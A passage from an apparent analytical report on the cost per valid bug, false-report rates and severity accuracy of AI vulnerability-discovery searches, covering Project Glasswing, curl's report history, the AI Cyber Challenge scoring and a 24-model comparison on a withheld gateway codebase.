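Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those accepted can rise with the number of attempts. They generated 200 programs for each task in a coding benchmark, accepted the first that passed the benchmark's basic tests, and used a larger set of hidden tests to judge whether it was right. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more often wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in one comparison. When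 the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest that the next section covers, also penalized wrong submissions.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula for mathematics problems. The chance that an accepted answer is false equals the share of all answers that are wrong but pass the check, divided by the share of all answers that pass. Suppose a check accepts 1 percent of wrong answers and a model rarely solves the problem. If 1 answer in 10 passes, about 10 percent of the accepted answers are false. If only 1 in 50 passes, about half of the accepted answers are false. A finding that turns up once in many runs is therefore more suspect than a common one, but its rarity alone is not enough reason to reject it.

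Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that pass the tests, a larger share of weaker models' programs are wrong. They also found that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, which Iyengar later confirmed. These results are compatible because the first is a share of accepted programs and the second is a share of wrong programs. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, so fewer of its accepted programs can be wrong even if each wrong one is more likely to pass. For vulnerability research, this suggests that a check tuned on an old model's false reports may let through a larger share of a new model's.

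Iyengar also studied systems that follow the majority vote of several model judges. In one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Adding judges lowers the precision ceiling whenever the acceptance rate for wrong answers rises by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. Suppose one judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, while a panel accepts 85 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, precision falls from 73 to 68 percent. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions, so a researcher has to test a panel on labeled examples before relying on it.

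### Project Glasswing's 90.6 percent

The largest public test of false reports comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview and to scan open-source software. According to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic had assessed 1,752 of those.

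| Verdict on findings that Mythos rated high or critical | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Valid, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

This is strong evidence that most of the assessed findings described something real. With 1,752 cases, the sampling error on the 90.6 percent is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. A bigger uncertainty is whether the assessed findings resemble the rest. Anthropic doesn't describe them as a random sample, and it puts severe findings first. If all 4,450 unassessed findings were false, which is very unlikely, only 26 percent of the 6,202 would be valid, so the overall figure depends heavily on extrapolation. Anthropic extrapolates from the assessed findings when it projects nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, which is 62.4 percent of 6,202.

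The severity ratings were less reliable. Reviewers lowered 31 percent of the 1,587 valid findings to medium severity or below. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. Those reports may have included findings of all severities, so the two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the larger one gives much less reason to trust the model's ratings.

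In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared these claims with Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings overall, of which only 2,736 had reached the ledger, with 202 marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Because withdrawals outnumbered fixes, Garrity questioned the true-positive rate, which Anthropic then gave as 91.4 percent.

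The comparison doesn't refute Anthropic's rate. *About this dashboard* explains that Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding was retracted, if it repeated a known issue, or if an edit to the details created a new entry. Even if all 245 withdrawn entries had been false, they would make up 9 percent of the ledger, close to the 8.6 percent of false findings that Anthropic's rate implies. A missing fix may only mean that a maintainer hasn't got to it, so the 202 fixes, or 0.8 percent of all findings, measure how far the work had progressed.

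Garrity's other objections are stronger. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings while its ledger listed 202, and its lists of CVE numbers didn't match either. Someone else had fixed 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. These count as true positives under Anthropic's rule, although they were of no use to the maintainers.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so the comparison excludes findings they rejected or hadn't reached. Still, the difference is in the same direction as the firms' downgrades. Where a maintainer's rating exists, it is the better one to use when counting "high-severity vulnerabilities found by AI".

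The May figure of 90.6 percent covered only findings that Mythos rated high or critical, while the November figure of 94.2 percent covers all severities and includes other Claude models. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the models improved.

More importantly, the rate doesn't describe most of the reports maintainers received. Dashboard text preserved by Openwall (2026), a security site, shows that as of May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its 1,596 disclosures (71 percent) without the outside check. By November the share was 63 percent. According to the dashboard, these reports may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but no published figure shows how many were valid.

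Anthropic attributes the small number of fixes to the human work involved. The company said in May that severe bugs took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Its own totals support this explanation. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of candidates grew by 14,947, or about 91 a day, while patched findings grew from 97 to 629, or about 3 a day.

### Curl's record

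Curl's record covers a longer period, and the same maintainers decided throughout which reports were valid. During 2025 and early 2026, the project received so many worthless AI-written reports that it closed its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, on February 1, 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15 to 16 percent now described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. By June, according to *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, curl was getting more than one report a day.

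So the precision of AI-assisted reports recovered to the level of mostly human ones. But at 15 percent, the team still reads more than six reports for each vulnerability, and that work doubles if the number of reports does. About another 43 percent were ordinary bugs, which are worth fixing but don't need urgent, private handling.

Three separate AI searches of curl in 2026 gave these results:

| Search | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities | 95% interval |
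|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos analysis, May | 5 | 1 (20%) | 4% to 62% |
| Trail of Bits engineer, June | 22 | 1 (5%) | 1% to 22% |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 5% to 24% |

The second row comes from *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in a collaboration with OpenAI, presumably using its models. The 22 issues varied in severity, so the engineer may not have claimed that all of them were vulnerabilities. All three intervals include curl's usual 15 percent, and they overlap too much to rank the searches.

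Much of the contrast with Glasswing's 90.6 percent probably comes from different definitions of a valid finding. Anthropic's rate includes flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, many of which curl's maintainers would call ordinary bugs. If ordinary bugs count, 91 percent of the OSS Scanner findings were valid, almost exactly the Glasswing rate. On this evidence, recent models seldom report nonexistent problems in curl but often overstate the importance of real ones. Stenberg reaches the same conclusion, calling the reports high quality but saying they claim vulnerabilities far too readily.

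The scanner was still useful despite its low precision. An Anthropic employee using it had also found a use-after-free in curl's handling of HTTP/2 uploads, which Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on the victim's machine. The curl project rated this flaw high severity and all five confirmed findings in the batch of 45 low, but a count of valid bugs weights all six equally.

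## Computing the cost per valid bug

Cost per valid bug combines the runs, reports and distinct bugs of the previous sections in one figure:

cost per valid bug = (runs × cost per run + reports × cost of review + setup) ÷ distinct valid bugs

The total cost includes spending on runs that found nothing and on reports that turned out to be wrong or duplicated. Setup costs cover building the harness, preparing the target and writing the checks. A researcher who reuses a harness on many programs can divide its cost among them, but should explain how. If a search finds no valid bugs, the cost per valid bug is undefined, so the researcher can report only the amount spent.

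The denominator counts root causes, so a bug found twice counts once. Galea Curmi and Wilde give a cost of $1.25 per confirmed vulnerability for GPT-5.5, but they added up the findings of two overlapping runs and so counted some bugs twice. Together the runs cost about $216 and found 111 distinct flaws, or $1.95 each.

### What the o3 runs cost

Heelan published no costs for the o3 experiment, but the number of input tokens and OpenAI's list prices give part of the answer.

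The runs took place before May 22, 2025. On June 10, OpenAI cut o3's price from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, according to Willison (2025). OpenAI confirmed the new prices in *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025) and said that the model had not changed. A complaint in the same forum thread supports the old prices. OpenAI charges half its normal price for batch processing, and a customer who ran a batch job soon after the announcement was still charged $5 and $20 per million tokens.

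| | One handler's code | All handlers' code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input tokens per run | 27,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens in 100 runs | 2.7 million | 10 million |
| Input cost before the price cut | $27 | $100 |
| Input cost after the price cut | $5.40 | $20 |

Input for both tests therefore cost about $127 when Heelan ran them, and would have cost about $25 three weeks after the post appeared.

The output cost is harder to estimate because nobody outside the experiment knows how much o3 wrote. In the smaller test, output cost more than input if the runs averaged more than 6,750 output tokens. An average of 10,000, which is only a guess, would add $40 per hundred runs at the old price. The smaller test would then have cost $67 and the larger one $140, for a total of $207. The total would be $167 at an average of 5,000 tokens and $287 at 20,000.

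Caching can lower these figures. Providers often charge less for the start of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model* (2025) gives a price of $0.50 per million cached input tokens after the cut. Within each of Heelan's tests, every run used the same code. If all runs after the first had read it from the cache, input for both tests would have cost about $6.50 instead of $25. Caching matters more for agents, which usually resend the whole conversation each time they call a tool.

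A cost per bug should be reported with the date of the prices used to calculate it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 percent three weeks after launch but left GPT-5.6 Sol's price unchanged. The same Luna runs could therefore cost about five times as much at early July prices as at August prices. If researchers publish token counts for uncached input, cached input and output, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

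Subscriptions complicate the calculation further. Suppose a researcher pays $200 for a monthly plan, makes runs that would have cost $2,000 at token prices, and finds 20 bugs. Each bug cost the researcher $10, but someone paying by the token would have spent $100 on each. The $10 figure is right for a subscriber who stays within the plan's limits, while the $100 figure is better for comparing models. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that their own costs mix actual charges with estimates at token prices, so small cost differences between the models they tested may come from billing.

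The model's bill is also only part of the cost. The 100 runs with one handler's code produced 8 correct reports and 28 false ones. One industrial study measured about 20 minutes of review per warning. At $90 an hour, an assumed rate that the rest of this section also uses, each report costs $30 to check. With a guessed $0.67 per run and no setup cost, the formula gives:

(100 × $0.67 + 36 × $30) ÷ 1 = $1,147

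The denominator is 1 because all eight correct reports describe the Kerberos bug. After the 80 percent cut in the model's price, the same search would cost $1,093, only about 5 percent less.

### The expected cost of a first hit

For a known bug that each run finds with probability p, the average number of runs needed for the first hit is 1/p. The search always needs one run. With probability 1 − p that run fails, and the search is back where it started. The average number of runs E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. Multiplying by the cost of a run gives:

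expected cost of a first hit = cost per run ÷ hit rate

At o3's 8 percent hit rate and $0.67 per run, the first hit takes 12.5 runs on average and costs about $8.40. In the larger test, the hit rate was 1 percent and each run cost perhaps $1.40, so the first hit would cost about $140 on average.

Giving o3 all the handlers raised the expected cost of finding the bug about 17-fold. Pricing only the successful runs would give $0.67 and $1.40, which could suggest that the cost had only doubled. The price of a successful run doesn't reflect the hit rate, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand runs can look as cheap as one that succeeds every time.

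A budget equal to the expected cost of a hit, $8.40, may run out before a hit occurs, and the 28 runs needed for a 90 percent chance of one would cost about $19. The confidence interval for the hit rate is 4.1 to 15 percent, which gives an expected cost between $4.50 and $16. These figures assume that recognizing a hit is free. If a person has to read every report, review adds an average of $10.80 per run, and the expected cost rises to about $143.

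The same formula works when the runs cover many targets. In a project described by Anthropic, agents examined 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. None had a known vulnerability. GPT-5 found new flaws in two, for a total of $3,476 in API fees. The average cost was $1.22 per contract. Dividing that by the hit rate of 0.07 percent gives $1,738 per vulnerable contract.

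The agents' attacks yielded $3,694 in simulation, for an average net gain of $109 per exploit according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*. Review costs unusually little here because the simulation shows whether an attack gains any money. But the calculation leaves out the researchers' time and rests on only two discoveries. That count is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.24 to 7.2 discoveries per search of this size, or a cost of about $480 to $14,000 per discovery. If the agents had missed either one, this search would probably have lost money.

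### Mythos's searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Carlini and colleagues used Claude Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that handles TCP, the protocol most internet connections use. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

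At least four different prices could describe this search:

| What is priced | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| The run that found the TCP flaw | Published figure | under $50 |
| An average run | $20,000 ÷ 1,000 | under $20 |
| An average finding, if there were 36 to 60 | $20,000 ÷ 60 to $20,000 ÷ 36 | about $330 to $560 |
| The TCP flaw, if the other findings are worth nothing | $20,000 ÷ 1 | up to $20,000 |

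Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed. Someone planning a similar search should budget for the whole $20,000. That works out to a few hundred dollars per bug if the smaller findings are useful enough to count, or $20,000 for one bug if they aren't.

Even the third row is not quite a cost per valid bug, because the published total does not show how many of the several dozen "findings" a person confirmed. The total also appears to cover only the runs, not the contractors who checked reports by hand. If a contractor spent two hours on each of 50 findings at $90 an hour, review would add $9,000.

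The harness had the model rank OpenBSD's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then told each agent to focus on a different file. Perhaps only a handful of the thousand runs looked closely at the TCP code. If so, the hit rate on that file may be far higher than 1 in 1,000, and most of the money went on searching the rest of the system. The $20,000 is what it cost to find the flaw without knowing where it was. Measuring how hard the flaw is to find would require repeated runs on that one file.

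The team also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs searching FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing audio and video. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in code that decodes H.264 video, along with several other vulnerabilities. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of these by the time of the announcement, which works out to about $3,300 per fixed bug. The true cost per valid bug is lower because many others were still going through private disclosure. Carlini and colleagues didn't consider the H.264 flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

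### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. Seven teams reached the final in 2025. Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* that their systems cost $359,000 in computing and language models, including $82,000 for the models, and that the cost per successful task was about $152.

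DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) compares the $152 with bug bounties, which can range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because a successful task was not necessarily a new vulnerability. It could be an input that triggered a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on another tool's warning, or a bundle linking these. One team could therefore succeed several times on the same flaw, and all seven teams could succeed on it separately.

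The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and 18 real ones that they had not. Using different costs and denominators gives very different results:

| Costs included | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| $359,000 to run the systems | Successful tasks | $152 |
| $359,000 to run the systems | 72 distinct vulnerabilities | about $5,000 |
| $359,000 to run the systems | 18 real vulnerabilities | about $20,000 |
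| The same, plus $14 million for development | 72 distinct vulnerabilities | about $199,000 |

The $152 figure may also count the same success many times. Dividing $359,000 by $152 implies about 2,360 successful tasks. Even if all seven teams had found all 72 flaws, produced all 54 of the patches that any team managed, judged all 13 warnings correctly and bundled every flaw, the total would be under 1,500. The most likely explanation is that the count includes repeated submissions. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team's system, Lacrosse, malfunctioned and produced more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single planted vulnerability. If those inputs are among the 2,360 successes, they roughly halved the published cost per task.

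Of these figures, $5,000 is the best estimate of the cost of a distinct vulnerability, but it includes the cost of writing patches, checking warnings and finding the same flaw up to seven separate times. A single team would have spent less but missed some of the 72 vulnerabilities. The teams used only about 38 percent of their $945,000 budget for computing and models, partly because several systems failed during the contest.

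This calculation leaves out development costs. Trail of Bits (2025), whose team came second, writes that each finalist received $2 million to improve its system during the preceding year. Dividing the total of $14 million among the 72 vulnerabilities would overstate the development cost of each, because the teams released their systems as open-source software that others can reuse. If people used them to find another 10,000 vulnerabilities, development would cost about $1,400 per vulnerability. The figure of $20,000 per real vulnerability also overstates the cost, because the systems spent much of their budget on planted flaws.

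### How the contest penalized wrong submissions

The contest also made wrong submissions costly. Under the scoring guide published by AIxCC (2025), the organizers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The fourth power makes the penalty tiny for careful teams and severe for those that guess:

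| Accurate submissions | Points lost |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |

An input that failed to reproduce a crash counted as inaccurate, as did a patch that fixed none of the challenge's flaws. Duplicates of a working input did not affect accuracy, so Lacrosse's 1,200 copies did not trigger the penalty, though a human maintainer would have been much less tolerant of them.

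The penalty for wrong submissions decided second place. Before it was applied, Theori led Trail of Bits 227.0 points to 220.0. Only 44 percent of Theori's submissions were correct, compared with 89 percent for Trail of Bits. According to Zhang and colleagues, Theori lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million, so the wrong submissions cost Theori $1.5 million.

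Applying the formula to Theori's overall accuracy would give a loss of 9.5 percent of its points, but the team lost 7.2 percent. The organizers calculated the multiplier separately for each challenge, so a team's loss depends on how many points it had earned on the challenges where it made mistakes. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain was more accurate overall than Theori, at 54 percent, but lost 8.1 percent of its points. Zhang and colleagues attribute both teams' low accuracy mostly to bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges.

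This scoring rule still gives false positives much less weight than they have in real triage. A system that is wrong half the time loses 6 percent of its points, but a person checking its output has to read, on average, two reports for each valid one.

### When review costs more than the model

If a share f of all reports are false, a reviewer reads 1/(1 − f) reports on average for each valid one. The cost of a valid finding, leaving out setup, is therefore:

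model cost per valid finding + cost of reviewing one report ÷ (1 − f)

Accounting for false reports can change a cost comparison. Among the configurations tested by Galea Curmi and Wilde, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.10 per valid finding and had a false-report rate of 30.1 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.87 and had a rate of 5.9 percent.

| Cost to review one report | DeepSeek V4 Flash, per valid finding | GPT-5.6 Sol, per valid finding |
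|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $0.10 | $0.87 |
| $0.50 | $0.82 | $1.40 |
| $2.09 | $3.09 | $3.09 |
| $30 | $43.02 | $32.75 |

A reviewer reads 1.43 reports per valid finding from DeepSeek and 1.06 from Sol. For each valid finding, DeepSeek saves $0.77 in model costs but requires 0.37 more reviews, so the total costs are equal when a review costs about $2.09. At $90 an hour, that pays for 84 seconds of work. If checking a report takes longer than that, Sol is cheaper overall, even though the model costs almost nine times as much.

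Only the time spent on false reports affects this break-even point. Valid reports may take longer, since somebody has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and contact the maintainer, but that work adds the same amount to both models' cost per valid finding. A team that can reject false reports quickly and automatically can therefore accept a less accurate model. At 50 cents per check, DeepSeek is still cheaper.

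Contrast Security gives a more extreme example, in which a $315 scan led to $128,000 of triage. On those figures, the scan was 0.2 percent of the total cost, so a free model would have saved almost nothing. Contrast sells application-security products and has a commercial interest in making this kind of triage look expensive, so its 400 to 1 ratio of triage to scan cost should not be treated as typical. The estimates above give a ratio of about 16 to 1 for Heelan's smaller test.

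Twenty minutes per report may also be too low for difficult code. Curl's security team needed some hours to assess the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos analysis. A searcher who sends unchecked reports to maintainers passes the work of review on to them, so a fair calculation includes the maintainers' time, even when they are volunteers.

### Weighting bugs by severity

A search that finds ten minor crashes has a lower cost per bug than one that spends the same amount and finds a single way to take over a computer. One way to account for severity is to give each bug a value and calculate the value found per dollar.

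In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use Microsoft's bug bounties for this. They had seven models search 12 components of the Windows kernel without source code and gave each model 3 million output tokens per component. Each report had to include a program that crashed the kernel. An automated judge ran these programs on fresh virtual machines and merged reports that a single fix would resolve.

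They valued a flaw that gives a local user more privileges at $8,000 and one that lets an attacker corrupt memory through network traffic or a disk image at $5,000. A flaw that leaks information counted as $2,000 and any other crash as $500. The table adds a hypothetical $30 human review of every report:

| Model | Unique bugs | Model cost per bug | Cost per bug with review | Estimated bounty per dollar of model cost |
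|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | $11 | $49 | $327 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | $23 | $76 | $120 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $37 | $73 | $69 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $165 | $215 | $14 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | $165 | $229 | $12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $175 | $210 | $16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | $386 | $446 | $8 |

Opus costs more per bug than Grok when only the model's bill is counted, but slightly less when review is included, because a larger share of its reports were valid and unique. It also finds more bounty value per dollar. DeepSeek has the lowest cost in every column, but it found only a sixth as many bugs as Sol. Someone who needs most of the bugs found can't rely on cost per bug alone, because a cheap model may stop finding new bugs long before the budget is spent.

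The bounties are maximum awards, not amounts Microsoft paid. The choice of weights also matters. Kim and colleagues count one privilege flaw as 16 ordinary crashes, while Galea Curmi and Wilde give critical flaws 5 points, high 4, medium 3 and low 2, so a critical flaw counts as only two and a half low ones. Publishing the number of bugs at each severity lets readers apply their own weights.

The model costs also leave out the automated judge, the virtual machines and some tokens that the agents did not record. The cost per bug also depends on the rule for accepting a bug. Kim and colleagues counted a bug if its program crashed the kernel in at least one of four attempts, which gave 248 bugs across the seven models at an average of $105 each. Requiring all four attempts to crash the kernel would have left 189 bugs and raised the average to $138. Many of the excluded bugs are probably real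 but depend on timing.

The $105 average counts a bug twice if two models found it. The team spent $53,500 on models across all its experiments and found 146 distinct flaws that still worked on a version of Windows released nine months later. That comes to $366 per distinct flaw.

A better setup can also lower the cost per bug. In these experiments, GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 bugs with Ghidra, a free tool that translates machine code into a more readable form, and 23 without it, using the same token budget. If the runs cost about the same with and without the tool, each bug cost about three times as much without it.

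### The rising cost of later bugs

Someone deciding whether to continue a search needs to know how much the next bug will cost to find. This is usually more than the average for the bugs already found, as it was in the repeated scans of Pillow.

Kim and colleagues counted the new bugs that each model found with each successive million output tokens per component. The costs below assume that each million tokens accounted for a third of a model's total spending:

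| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.7 | 18 bugs, $76 each | 6 bugs, $229 each | 1 bug, $1,373 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 bugs, $7 each | 7 bugs, $10 each | 2 bugs, $35 each |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 bugs, $28 each | 22 bugs, $65 each | 43 bugs, $33 each |

Before review costs, Grok's final bug cost more than eight times its average of $165 per bug. All 18 reports Grok submitted in the first stage were valid and unique, but only 1 of its last 12 reports described a new bug. Reviewing those 12 at $30 each would bring the cost of the final bug to about $1,730. For a company that values an average kernel bug at $1,000, Grok's search was worthwhile overall but should have stopped earlier.

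GPT-6 Sol did not follow this pattern. Its cost per new bug more than doubled in the second stage and then fell by about half in the third. A researcher who stopped after the second stage because the cost was rising would have missed 43 bugs.

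## A controlled comparison of 24 model configurations

In October 2026, Galea Curmi and Wilde published yield, false-report rates and costs for 24 model configurations that had all searched the same code. A configuration combines a model, its reasoning settings and the agent software that runs it. The study included cheap models and models that anyone can download, and the flaws they searched for were still undisclosed at the time. Many similar studies test a few expensive models on flaws that are already public.

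### From the scan to a confirmed bug

The target was a gateway that passes requests from applications to the language models of several providers. The researchers call it Conduit and withhold its real name because some of the flaws are still unpatched. They ran every configuration twice on the same version of the code, for 48 runs in total. The source code is public, so a model's training data may have included it.

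DeepSec's pattern matching picked about 150 files for the agents to investigate. Each resulting report then had to pass several checks:

1. The model that wrote the report re-examined it, reading the code without running it, and kept or rejected it.
2. The researchers split reports that combined several flaws and matched each claim to a shared list of root causes.
3. A model from a different family reviewed each new root cause against the source code.
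4. A demonstration had to reproduce the flaw on an isolated copy.

Each configuration could be credited with a bug only once per run. The final list has 1,091 entries, of which 841 are confirmed, 243 are false and 7 are unresolved. The 48 runs account for 776 of the confirmed entries (265 security flaws and 511 ordinary bugs). The other 65 came from reports that the models had rejected on re-examination and from the study's separate harness experiment, so the findings that the models kept in the 48 runs missed some bugs even in this small set of files.

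Models did much of the checking, and Conduit's maintainers did not assess every flaw on the list. The maintainers might consider some of these flaws tolerable risks, or might already block them with protections outside the code, such as a network firewall.

### Different winners on yield, precision and cost

False-report rates ran from 5.5 to 34.5 percent, and the cost per valid security finding from $0.01 to $2.90. The table includes the configurations at both ends of each range:

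| Configuration | Valid security findings per run | False-report rate | Published cost per finding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50.0 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
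| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.5 | 12.8% | $2.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

GLM-5.3 found the most security flaws but ranked 11th for its false-report rate and tied for 13th on cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had the lowest false-report rate but ranked 19th for flaws found. Gemma, a small model from Google, was the cheapest per finding but found fewer flaws than all but one other configuration.

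Still, most of the 24 configurations are hard to justify on these figures. Seventeen of them do worse on all three measures than at least one of the other seven. Those seven are all the configurations in the table except Minimax-M3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and no configuration beats any of them on all three measures. GPT-5.6 Luna alone beats 14 of the 17, though sometimes by very little. For example, its false-report rate was 10.6 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for Composer-2.5, a model from the coding tool Cursor.

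Luna also found the most flaws labeled critical or high, with 60.5 per run. These labels come from the models' own reports, and the researchers say that maintainers' feedback usually shows them to be too high. The three models in Echo's test on open-source projects also overrated severity. Mitchell reports that they rated 45 percent of their findings high or critical, and only 26 percent kept that rating after validation.

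In its announcement, *Introducing deepsec*, Vercel estimates that its DeepSec harness has a false-positive rate of roughly 10 to 20 percent. Vercel built the harness around two strong models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On Conduit, eight of the 24 configurations fell within that range, five had lower rates and eleven had higher ones. A harness's false-positive rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which model was used.

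### What self-review discarded

The false-report rates cover only the reports a model kept after re-examining its own work. A model can get a low rate either by making few mistakes or by rejecting anything doubtful, including real flaws.

Galea Curmi and Wilde checked the rejected reports for 12 of the 24 configurations, counting security flaws and ordinary bugs together. The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. Later review found that 680 of these (55%) were valid, 541 were false and 11 were unclear.

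The actual loss was much smaller, because a model often rejected one report of a bug and kept another. When each bug is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 valid findings and lost 455, or about 10 percent. Even so, the researchers added 27 confirmed flaws to their list only because they reviewed the rejected reports.

The loss differed greatly between models:

| Configuration | Reports not kept | Of those, valid | Share of its valid findings that it kept |
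|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 6 | 98.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 184 | 108 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 209 | 86 | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 100 | 66 | 77.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 have almost the same false-report rate, but Sol barely filtered its findings, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected more than a fifth of its valid ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected nearly as large a share and still had a false-report rate of 30.1 percent, so strict self-review doesn't guarantee precision. Grok's self-review only did harm in these two runs, since all nine reports it rejected were valid.

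### Recomputing the cost of a GLM-5.3 bug

Like GPT-5.5's $1.25, GLM-5.3's published cost counts a bug twice if both runs found it. The model found 127 security flaws in one run and 115 in the other, with 82 in common, which allows the same correction:

1. Findings added up over both runs: 127 + 115 = 242.
2. Total spending: 242 × $0.87 = about $211.
3. Distinct bugs: 242 − 82 = 160.
4. Cost per distinct bug: $211 / 160 = about $1.32.

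The cost per distinct bug over two runs is the published cost multiplied by one plus the Jaccard overlap, because the published figure counts bugs found in both runs twice. Overlaps in this study ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, so the cost per distinct bug is 35 to 83 percent higher than published. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same published cost as GLM-5.3, $0.87, but its two runs overlapped more, so each distinct bug cost $1.38.

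For a single run, $0.87 per bug is the right estimate, since no bug can be counted twice. A second run of GLM-5.3 costs about another $105 and adds 39 bugs on average, at $2.70 each.

Repetition can't make up for Gemma's low yield in the same way. Its two runs together cost less than 50 cents but found only 23 distinct security flaws, and the second run added just two on average.

All these figures leave out the cost of matching reports, the independent review and the demonstrations.

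### How much one configuration found

GLM-5.3 found 160 distinct flaws, the most of any configuration and 60.4 percent of the 265 found in the whole study. Depending on the configuration, a single run found on average between 68 and 91 percent of the flaws found in two runs.

Of the 265 security flaws, 38 (14.3 percent) were found by exactly one model. The share was higher for ordinary bugs, at 181 of 511 (35 percent), and higher still in Echo's test, where 83 percent of the issues were found by only one of the three models. The number of models explains at least some of the difference between the two tests. With 24 configurations and two runs of each, a bug found by one configuration has 46 chances to turn up in another's runs, compared with only a few in Echo's test.

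Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that the models complement one another and that a team should combine several. This is probably right, but the 60.4 percent figure compares two runs of GLM-5.3 with 48 runs of 24 configurations, and more runs of GLM-5.3 would also have found more flaws. Applying the Chao2 estimator to its two lists gives a total of about 179 flaws, or 67 percent of the 265. Chao2 is a lower bound, and two runs provide very little data, so GLM-5.3 might have come closer to the full list after 48 runs. The study can't separate the benefit of adding models from that of repeating the search.

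The comparison also gives little reason to run all 24 configurations. The 38 flaws that only one model found average 1.6 per configuration, so dropping a typical configuration would lose one or two of the 265 flaws. A small set of models could find most of them, but choosing the best set requires knowing which model found which flaw.

### Separating the prompt from the call graph

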